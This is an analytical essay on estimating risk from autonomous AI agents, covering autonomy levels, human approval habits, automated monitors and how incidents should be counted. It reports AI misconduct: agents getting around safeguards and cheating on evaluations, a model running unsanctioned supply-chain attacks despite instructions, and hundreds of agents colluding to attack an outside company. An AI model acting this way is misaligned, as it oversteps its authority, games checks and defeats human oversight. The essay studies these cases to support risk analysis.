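Comparing products gives better evidence that capability is only part of the explanation. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a regular report from Anthropic (2026) on how people use its models, scores the AI's autonomy from 1 to 5 and finds it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the company's chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arises because users delegate more of the same task. Producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of exchange in the chat and office products but a single prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions that used the same model, Sonnet, the difference was still 0.26 points. Anthropic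 infers that the product probably matters more than the model, though some of the difference may arise because people who like to delegate are more likely to choose Claude Code.

Users can give models less autonomy even as the models improve. According to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's January 2026 data, the share of "directive" chats, in which the user sets a task and Claude completes it without follow-up questions, fell from 39 to 32 per cent. Anthropic suspects that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, led people to work with the model on more complicated projects. These figures don't cover agents separately.

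To show the size of the overhang, Anthropic compares its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours, and according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the later Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The gap between 42 minutes and five hours doesn't measure the overhang, because METR counts the time a person would need, while Anthropic counts the time the agent runs, and an agent may do five hours of human work in much less. The overhang may still be real, but the idea is also convenient for companies that earn more when customers delegate more. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar claims.

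If there is an overhang, autonomy can rise without a new model, as users grow more confident or a developer changes a setting. An analyst who revises a risk estimate only when a model is released would miss this rise. The change can also be fast. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic estimated Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic released better models in those six months, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from capability and how much from trust.

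The same report describes how the company replaced some human checking. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time, and an automated monitor examines every action before it runs. In August the monitor blocked over 21,000 actions, about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A team of people could review the blocked actions but could not have read all billion. A risk model therefore has to use the monitor's rate of missed harmful actions in place of the engineer's, and that rate cannot be worked out from the number of blocked actions.

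### Autonomy as a design choice

In their essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. They distinguish five roles for the user and illustrate each with the same agent, keeping its model, its tools and the request for a research report unchanged.

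| User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| Observer | Reads the activity logs and can shut the agent down |

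A very capable agent can work at the first level if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can work at the last level if its tasks are simple. Feng, McDonald and Zhang criticize developers for assessing, in their safety frameworks, only whether a model can complete a dangerous task alone. They argue that an agent that needs only a user's click of approval to succeed carries similar risk to one that succeeds alone. They propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change.

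This view treats autonomy as something a company can set, so a risk analyst can ask how much risk each level would add. But the level of autonomy in use may differ from the one the company chose. Anthropic describes autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the product, and found that users gradually changed how they supervised the same tool. Greater capability also makes a strict setting harder to keep. A developer can require approval for each of ten actions, but with 500 actions per prompt the user would spend the day approving them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in long chains. It recommends keeping human decisions for selected points, according to how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing approval only when an agent has proved reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather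 than granted by default".

The rarer the harm, the more evidence an agent needs to earn autonomy. If an agent completes n tasks without a harmful action, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the coding agent produces a destructive command in fewer than one task in 5,000, the company would need 15,000 clean tasks, which it would have in under four months. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million tasks, it would need 3 million clean tasks, or 60 years of use. Earned autonomy is therefore a sound rule for frequent, moderate harms, but no company will collect enough evidence about rare, severe ones before it next changes models, so it has to rely on limits to what the agent can reach.

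### Approval without attention

An approver who doesn't read the requests is effectively an observer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn of "meaningless rubber stamping", and software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe something close to it. One often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Several didn't always read the reasoning the agent displayed, because it took too much time or contained too much information. Another felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

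Interviews can show that a habit exists but not how common it is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97 per cent of permission requests before August 2026, when the company stopped making manual approval the default on its individual and team plans. That rate does not by itself show carelessness, because careful users would also approve nearly all requests if few were dangerous.

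Haste can raise the failure rate more than a simple average suggests. Suppose the engineer misses one destructive command in ten when she has time and one in two when she is rushed, and that she is rushed for a third of the year. If the commands arrive evenly through the year, she misses 23 per cent of them. But she is rushed before deadlines, when the company also gives the agent the most work. If half of the year's destructive commands arrive in those weeks, she misses 30 per cent.

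### Taking over when automation fails

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examined this problem for decades before coding agents existed. Many of them expect more automation to improve results while it works but leave people less able to cope when it breaks down. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They had tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared people using more and less automated systems for tasks such as finding faults in a process. In some experiments the automation then failed, and participants had to do the work by hand. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated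 the ranking with performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed. Participants with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on (−0.29).

The harm seemed to begin mainly when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Coding agents go further, since they choose commands and run them. The experiments may understate the problem for coding agents, because the participants went back to a task they had recently practised, while an engineer may have to repair code she never wrote or read.

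Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can work out from simple ones. If they are right, an analyst can't apply a figure from the meta-analysis to a company's engineers, and would have to measure how well those engineers recover when their own agents fail.

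*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier studies of driving also disagree. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more when a partly automated system was on, while others did not.

In an event tree, recovery is one more branch. Suppose that when the backup fails, the engineer can rebuild the data from other records half the time because she knows the system well. The company then loses data permanently 0.025 times a year instead of 0.05. After she has left the system to the agent for a year, she can rebuild the data only one time in five, and the rate of permanent loss rises to 0.04 a year. The change would not show up in the agent's performance or the company's settings.

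### Safer tools and riskier use

People may also take more risks because a tool has become safer. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that riskier driving had cancelled out the benefits of American car-safety rules. His figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents, without reducing total road deaths. Other researchers disputed his methods and his conclusion. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence of riskier driving. This work supports treating compensation as a possibility to measure rather than assuming that it always cancels out the benefit.

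Even a small increase in an AI agent's autonomy could cancel a large improvement in its reliability. Suppose a new model halves the software company's destructive commands from ten a year to five. The engineer had been checking every command and missing one destructive command in ten. If the company now lets one command in nine through without a check, the share of destructive commands that get past her doubles to 0.2 (1/9 + 8/9 × 0.1), and permanent losses return to 0.05 a year. The company might consider this a modest reduction in checking for a model that makes half as many mistakes.

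Anthropic's staff may fit this pattern. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may have intervened less because less went wrong, in which case the work was as well supervised as before. Or they may have trusted the agent more and missed more of its remaining mistakes. The number of interventions isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by planting known bad commands and counting how many the staff stop.

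AI users can also put other people at risk, as Peltzman's drivers do. A driver who feels safer and speeds up gets home sooner, but part of the added danger falls on pedestrians. When the software company drops a check, its engineer saves time, but if the agent then deletes a database, the customers lose their records. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore drop more checks than its customers would accept.

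## How capability changes the chance that a task goes wrong

In the software company example, the agent issued destructive commands half as often per task after the upgrade in one version and a tenth as often in another, but both rates are invented. At a real company, the probability of a harmful action per task could fall, stay level or rise after an upgrade. A better model makes fewer mistakes on any given task, but people respond by giving it harder tasks, and it can also cause harm that a weaker model would have failed to cause. Few researchers have measured harmful actions per task directly, so most of the evidence is about how often models fail at tasks.

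### Failure on a fixed task

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software and cybersecurity, and had AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fitted a curve of the agents' success rate against the time each task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. Claude Mythos Preview has since reached at least 16 hours.

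Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. With t for the length of the task and h for the 50% horizon, the formula is:

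chance of failure = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

A better model fails less often on a fixed task. An agent with a one-hour horizon fails a 15-minute task 16 per cent of the time (1 − 2^(−0.25)), while an agent with a four-hour horizon fails it 4 per cent of the time. For one-hour tasks, Ord's model gives a failure rate of about 50 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4 per cent or less for Claude Mythos Preview.

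### Failure when tasks get longer

People who have a better model seldom keep giving it the same tasks. Suppose that when the horizon grows from one hour to four, users move from 15-minute tasks to one-hour tasks. Each task is still a quarter of the horizon, so the agent still fails 16 per cent of the time. The model has become four times as capable by METR's measure, and the chance that a task fails hasn't changed. (Per hour of human work, failures have fallen to a quarter, so the result depends on the unit.)

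Ord's model simplifies METR's fitted curve, which has a second parameter for how steeply success declines with task length. In METR's fit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks, about a quarter of its horizon, whereas Ord's formula predicts that success rate at 19 minutes. Hamilton (2026) added a parameter to Ord's model to let the failure rate change during a task. The rate seemed to fall as the task went on for every AI model tested and for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong.

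The table shows the chance of failure under each version. The last column uses 0.6 for Hamilton's parameter, the low end of the range for leading models. A value of 1 would give Ord's constant rate.

| Task length | 50% horizon | Constant rate (Ord) | METR's fitted curve | Falling rate (Hamilton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 hour | 16% | 20% | 26% |
| 15 minutes | 4 hours | 4% | 6% | 12% |
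| 1 hour | 4 hours | 16% | 20% | 26% |
| 2 hours | 4 hours | 29% | 33% | 37% |

The first and third rows match in every column because each formula depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon. So when tasks grow as fast as the horizon, the chance of failure stays the same even if the failure rate isn't constant, as long as the curve keeps its shape from one model to the next. The versions differ more in the second row. If the failure rate falls during a task, a large share of failures comes early, and reliability on short tasks improves less than Ord's model predicts.

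Researchers still disagree about whether the failure rate rises or falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve cannot settle the question because it averages over tasks of unequal difficulty. For example, if an agent has a 50 per cent chance of failing in each hour on half of a set of long tasks and a 10 per cent chance on the other half, 30 per cent of runs fail in the first hour. Runs on the hard tasks tend to fail sooner, so only 24 per cent of the remaining runs fail in the second hour, although no task has become easier. Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

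Zhao looked for better evidence in METR's repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in METR's first data release, the results suggest that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, but this relies on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising rate, with a collapse in as few as sixteen steps when the agent directs itself. If the rate rises, a company should be able to make a long job safer by breaking it into short ones with fresh starts, and an estimate that treats every action as equally risky will be too low for the longest runs.

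Real tasks seem to be growing more slowly than the horizon, though the comparison is rough. Anthropic estimates that the freelance value of the work in an average Claude Code session rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 80 per cent in six months. If value tracks length, the average task has become shorter relative to the horizon, and a 16 per cent failure rate would have fallen to about 11 per cent. Users would then have used part of the improvement to attempt longer tasks, while the rest reduced failures. The heaviest users may have used all of it for longer tasks, since the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in little more than three months.

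METR's data also stop well short of the low failure rates that matter for serious harm. In the 2025 paper, METR could not confidently measure horizons at a 95 per cent success rate. Extrapolated further, Ord's formula implies that an agent with a four-hour horizon achieves 99.9 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about 21 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss (2026) in which allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed even the 80 per cent horizon by about a factor of ten.

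### From failure to harm

A failed task is usually harmless. The agent produces code that doesn't run or a report that someone has to redo. If the software company's agent fails 16 per cent of its 50,000 tasks a year, it fails about 8,000 times, but it issues only ten destructive commands. Even if all ten came from failed tasks, only one failure in 800 would be dangerous. If that share rose to one in 400, the harmful-action probability could double while the failure rate stayed the same.

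There is some reason to expect such a change when tasks get harder. METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have done so. Overreaching here means knowingly going beyond what the user intended, for example by getting around a safeguard. If difficulty prompts this behaviour, moving from 15-minute to one-hour tasks could raise the harmful-action probability even though the agent fails no more often.

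A successful task can also be harmful. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on its long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The measured time horizon depends on how evaluators score runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of 16 hours, but cheated in 10 of those 50. If the cheats count as failures, the success rate is 40 per cent, and the horizon falls to about 12 hours under Ord's formula and about 11 under METR's curve. If the cheating runs are excluded, the agent has 40 successes in 90 runs, and Ord's formula gives nearly 14 hours. More of the reported progress could depend on this choice as models get stronger and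 tasks get longer.

A risk analyst should not let the evaluator's score decide whether a run counts as dangerous. An agent that breaks into the system that scores its work has taken a harmful action whether the evaluator records a pass, a failure or nothing. An analyst who treated the failure rate as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful action would miss every such run recorded as a pass.

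### Whether reliability keeps pace

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents had become more dependable as well as more accurate. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

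Over 24 months of releases, agents' overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools, but some did much worse when the same request was worded differently.

The score was designed to be independent of accuracy, so it does not show that newer models go wrong as often as older ones. For one of its components, outcome consistency, the researchers scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that improves from one success in five runs to four in five scores 0.36 both times, although its failure rate has dropped from 80 to 20 per cent. Flat consistency is therefore compatible with the falling failure rates in METR's data.

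A few good results are weak grounds for trusting an inconsistent agent. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, a user who tries it once will probably see a success and may stop checking. The agent's stated confidence helps only partly. On average, recent models' stated confidence matched their success rate better than older models' did, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, and for some of the newest models it was worse.

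Agents' results were more consistent on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), whom Zhao cites, found that when METR ran an agent several times on a task, the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of cases. They would have expected about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. When outcomes repeat like this, a company can find the tasks its agent handles badly by testing it on them. A single test is weak evidence about the next attempt when outcomes vary, as they did in Rabanser's benchmarks.

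The result that comes closest to measuring the harmful-action probability is from Rabanser and colleagues, who used a language model to check each τ-bench run for four kinds of rule violation, such as charging a customer the wrong amount or changing a booking without authority. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and each developer's most capable models had the best records. Serious violations were rare.

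This is evidence that more capable models are less likely to take harmful actions on a fixed set of tasks, but only for common harms. An agent that broke no rule in any of the 130 runs (five runs of 26 tasks) could still have a true rate of 2.3 per cent (3/130), more than a hundred times the coding agent's one in 5,000. The researchers mention in passing a real example of the rarer kind of harm, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. The benchmark also keeps the tasks the same for every model, so it doesn't measure what users would do differently with a better model.

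### Damage a weaker model could not do

The harmful-action probability can be split into two factors:

harmful-action probability = chance that the agent attempts the action × chance that it is able to carry it out

Suppose an old model tries to break out of its restricted environment once in 10,000 tasks and never succeeds. Its attempts add nothing to the probability of a harmful action. A new model that tries half as often but always succeeds adds one harmful action per 20,000 tasks. The new model is more dangerous even though the first factor, the rate of attempts, is lower.

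The chance that a task goes wrong can jump between model generations. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The task was to gain control of the network's most protected part. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

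The conditions favoured the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, some standard protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, also reports a sharp increase in cyber capability. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any of the hardest.

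METR found a similar limit when it asked whether agents inside AI companies could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. METR also discloses that the companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without public notice.

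These results concern ability. AISI had told the models to break in during the network test, so the test gives no estimate of how often they would try without being asked. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) examines unprompted attempts. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that others rely on in order to reach its users. AISI gave models a cybersecurity exercise and recorded whether they went on to attack software outside it.

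*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

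AISI ran the test before Astra's release. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk, and AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block attacks. Testing without the classifiers suits a risk model well, because the harmful-action probability counts actions before any safeguard stops them. The classifiers' effect belongs in the conditional failure probability.

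Other features of the test make it hard to apply the percentages to real use. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. A simulated attack that succeeds might also fail against real software. The technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that some runs ran out of budget partway through an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. Part of the gap between Astra and Sol could therefore exist because Astra got further on the same budget, not because it was more willing to attack. GPT-5.5's rate of zero comes from a smaller sample. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of this kind in its own assessment.

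OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion, describing Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope and citing a simulation that used more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out outside findings that undercut this claim, though OpenAI's longer safety document did describe them.

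Both sets of results could be right, because internal coding tasks are mostly ordinary work, while AISI built its exercises to resemble those in which agents had already attacked real targets. Suppose the software company's new model halves the rate of harmful actions on ordinary tasks, from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000, but one task in 1,000 resembles AISI's exercise and AISI's percentages apply to it. Of 50,000 tasks, 50 would resemble the exercise. The old model would cause about 10 harmful actions on ordinary tasks and 3 on those 50, or 13 in all. The new model would cause 5 and nearly 15, or about 20. The new model would be safer if fewer than about one task in 2,300 resembled the exercise. A company that uses its agent for security work is far more likely to pass that threshold than one that uses it to write web pages.

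### Averages over all users

The average failure rate across all users can rise even when the model becomes safer for every group. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which can happen when the group with the higher failure rate grows fastest.

Suppose the software company's office staff use the agent for documents and its engineers use it on live systems. The new model halves the probability of a harmful action for both groups. The engineers find it so much more useful that they give it sixteen times as many tasks, while the office staff give it the same number as before.

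| | Tasks, old model | Harmful actions per 10,000 tasks | Harmful actions per year | Tasks, new model | Harmful actions per 10,000 tasks | Harmful actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 40,000 | 1 | 4 | 40,000 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Engineers | 10,000 | 6 | 6 | 160,000 | 3 | 48 |
| Everyone | 50,000 | 2 | 10 | 200,000 | 2.5 | 50 |

The average rises from 2 to 2.5 harmful actions per 10,000 tasks. An analyst who knew only that tasks had quadrupled and that the model was twice as safe would expect 20 initiating events a year, but the company has 50 because the mix of people setting tasks also changed. If that mix had stayed the same, the average would have halved to 1, so the shift towards engineers multiplied it by 2.5. Together, the three changes multiply the number of initiating events by 4 × 0.5 × 2.5, or 5.

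With these rates, the average chance that a task goes wrong rises once engineers set more than 60 per cent of the tasks. Some real use is shifting in this direction. The share of Claude Code sessions spent deploying and running software rose by half in six months, and better models probably increase the number of coding tasks sooner than the number of translations.

A change in the mix of tasks can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose the new model is no safer than the old one and all 150,000 extra tasks come from the office staff. The company then has 25 harmful actions in 200,000 tasks, and its average falls from 2 to 1.25 per 10,000 tasks. Its managers might attribute the drop to the model and let the engineers skip some of their checks, although the engineers' tasks are as dangerous as before.

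To avoid both errors, the company needs a separate rate for each kind of task and a forecast of how many tasks of each kind people will set. Each kind has to be narrow enough that the mix of tasks within it doesn't shift. If the engineers move from test servers to customer databases, a single rate for engineers has the same fault as a single rate for everyone. But narrower groups contain fewer harmful actions. The engineers' tasks produce only six a year, so splitting those across three kinds of work leaves about two in each, too few to tell a real change in the rate from chance.

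## What to count as one event

The coding agent issues one destructive command per 5,000 tasks, or ten a year. An analyst can express this frequency in other units. Suppose 100 employees assign the tasks, and each task takes half an hour and 40 actions.

| Unit of exposure | Amount per year | Destructive commands per unit | Destructive commands per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
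| Task | 50,000 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| Hour | 25,000 | 0.0004 | 10 |
| Action | 2,000,000 | 0.000005 | 10 |

Every row gives the right answer because its rate and exposure use the same unit, but combining a rate from one row with the exposure from another gives a wrong answer. Suppose another company gives its agent 1,000 two-hour tasks a year, and the agent takes 0.0001 harmful actions per hour. The agent works 2,000 hours, so the company should expect 0.2 harmful actions a year. The rate per task is 0.0002, and 1,000 tasks at that rate also give 0.2. But an analyst who multiplies the 2,000 hours by the rate per task gets 0.4, because this counts the length of the task twice. With eight-hour tasks, the same mistake would make the estimate eight times too high. The mistake is easy to make with AI statistics because METR measures capability in hours, Anthropic counts turns, sessions and tool calls,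 and OpenRouter counts tokens.

The two units give different predictions when the pattern of use changes. If next year's 1,000 tasks last four hours each, the hourly rate predicts 0.4 harmful actions and the rate per task predicts 0.2. Hours are the better unit if the agent can go astray at any point in its work, while tasks are better if the danger lies in a step that each task contains once, such as installing the finished program on a live system. The company can check its records to see whether four-hour tasks have produced twice as many harmful actions per task as two-hour ones. Neither unit works well for some events, such as insider theft. An employee who uses the agent to steal from the company is one thief however many tasks she sets, so the number of employees is probably the best measure of exposure.

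### Nineteen actions in ten runs

A count of events also needs a unit. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no resulting harm.

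Dividing by the 122 runs gives a frequency of 0.16 unsanctioned actions per run and a 0.08 probability that a run contains at least one. The two differ by a factor of about two because affected runs contained 1.9 such actions on average. The differences between models are larger than this.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
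| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 0.16 |

The actions also came in clusters. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had been independent, they would have occurred in about 14 of its runs, but they occurred in 9. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one agent's sustained line of activity. The runs were not fully separate either, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left.

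An event tree should count separate paths to harm, because each path makes its own demands on the safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, then took several more actions to persuade the project's maintainer, who refused. That was one path, and arguably one demand on the maintainer's judgement. Suppose a maintainer wrongly accepts one harmful submission in ten. An analyst who counts 19 demands expects 1.9 acceptances, one who counts 10 expects 1, and one who counts a single demand expects 0.1. If persistence wears maintainers down, the chance of failure on that single demand should be higher than one in ten, but the count should stay at one.

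AISI cautions that it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task, although some agents with correct instructions did the same. The 0.16 is therefore a rate per run of a hard hacking exercise with open internet access. Multiplying it by the number of office tasks at a company would not give a meaningful estimate of how many events to expect there.

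### Seven hundred agents

In the same month, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI accepted METR's figure.

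If the evaluation had 30,000 agents (an invented figure within METR's range), an analyst could divide the 700 attackers by 30,000 and conclude that each agent has a 2.3 per cent chance of attacking an outside company. If the agents had acted independently, a repeat of the evaluation would almost certainly produce between 600 and 800 attackers. METR's account makes independence hard to believe. Many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and one of them started the main message board while asking for help. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours, and later arrivals read there about projects already under way. One agent directed much of the work, and 9 of the 30 agents whose records METR sampled at random had received assignments that originated with it. Without the message board, the same 30,000 agents might have produced a handful of attackers or none.

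For estimating frequency, the attack is therefore much closer to one event than to 700. It may be more than one, because agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one and so had found a way to communicate at least twice. An analyst forecasting such attacks should count the evaluations that combine impossible tasks with a shared channel, because the number of agents matters much less if those conditions are absent.

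But recording the attack as one ordinary event would understate its danger. METR found that agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The conditional failure probability is therefore higher for 700 cooperating agents than for one. Treating them as 700 independent attempts would overstate the danger. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, the calculated chance of at least one success would be 99.9 per cent, but agents that all depend on the same weakness will all fail if the target has repaired it. It is safer to estimate the failure probability for the whole attack, given its size, and multiply it by the frequency of such attacks.

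### What clustering does to the arithmetic

Clustering leaves the average number of events unchanged:

events per year = clusters per year × average events per cluster

It does change how much the total varies from year to year. Suppose the software company's ten destructive commands a year arrive independently. The chance of a year without any is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose they arrive in batches of five, because the company copies each faulty instruction to five agents. It then has two batches a year on average, and the chance of a year without any is e^(−2), or about one in seven. Managers who see such a year may credit a new model or a new rule when the average rate hasn't changed.

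When commands come in batches, the log also gives the company less information about the true rate than the same number of independent commands would. After a year with ten independent commands, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 4.8 to 18.4 a year. If the ten commands came in two batches, there were only two independent events, and the interval runs from about 1 to 36 commands a year. Safeguards also tend to fail together, because an engineer who approves the first command in a batch will probably approve the other four, so the losses arrive together too.

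### Incident counts without a count of use

The best-known statistics on AI incidents don't include a measure of exposure. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports 362 incidents in 2025 against 233 in 2024, a rise of 55 per cent. Both counts come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The 2024 figure is the same as in the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), although the database keeps revising its totals for past years. If editors have since added incidents from 2024, the rise in the current database is smaller than 55 per cent. Comparing the first published totals may still be fairer, because the editors had about the same time to collect each year's cases.

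The count is a product of at least three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

ChatGPT's weekly users, a rough measure of exposure, grew 3.2-fold between October 2024 and October 2025. If all AI use grew that much and editors caught the same share of incidents, incidents per unit of use fell by about half. If editors caught only half as large a share, the rate hardly changed. If the use that leads to incidents grew more slowly than ChatGPT use, the rate may have risen. The 55 per cent rise is compatible with all three possibilities. Stanford HAI notes that the database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, so the share reported also depends on what journalists find interesting.

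What the database treats as one incident matters as much here as in the Hugging Face attack. One of the chapter's examples is a wave of scams with many victims, in which fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong. The OECD's monitor gathers incidents automatically from news in several languages. It averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026, nearly as many each month as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both series rise steeply, which is some evidence that the number of incidents is growing, but not that a given use of AI has become more dangerous.

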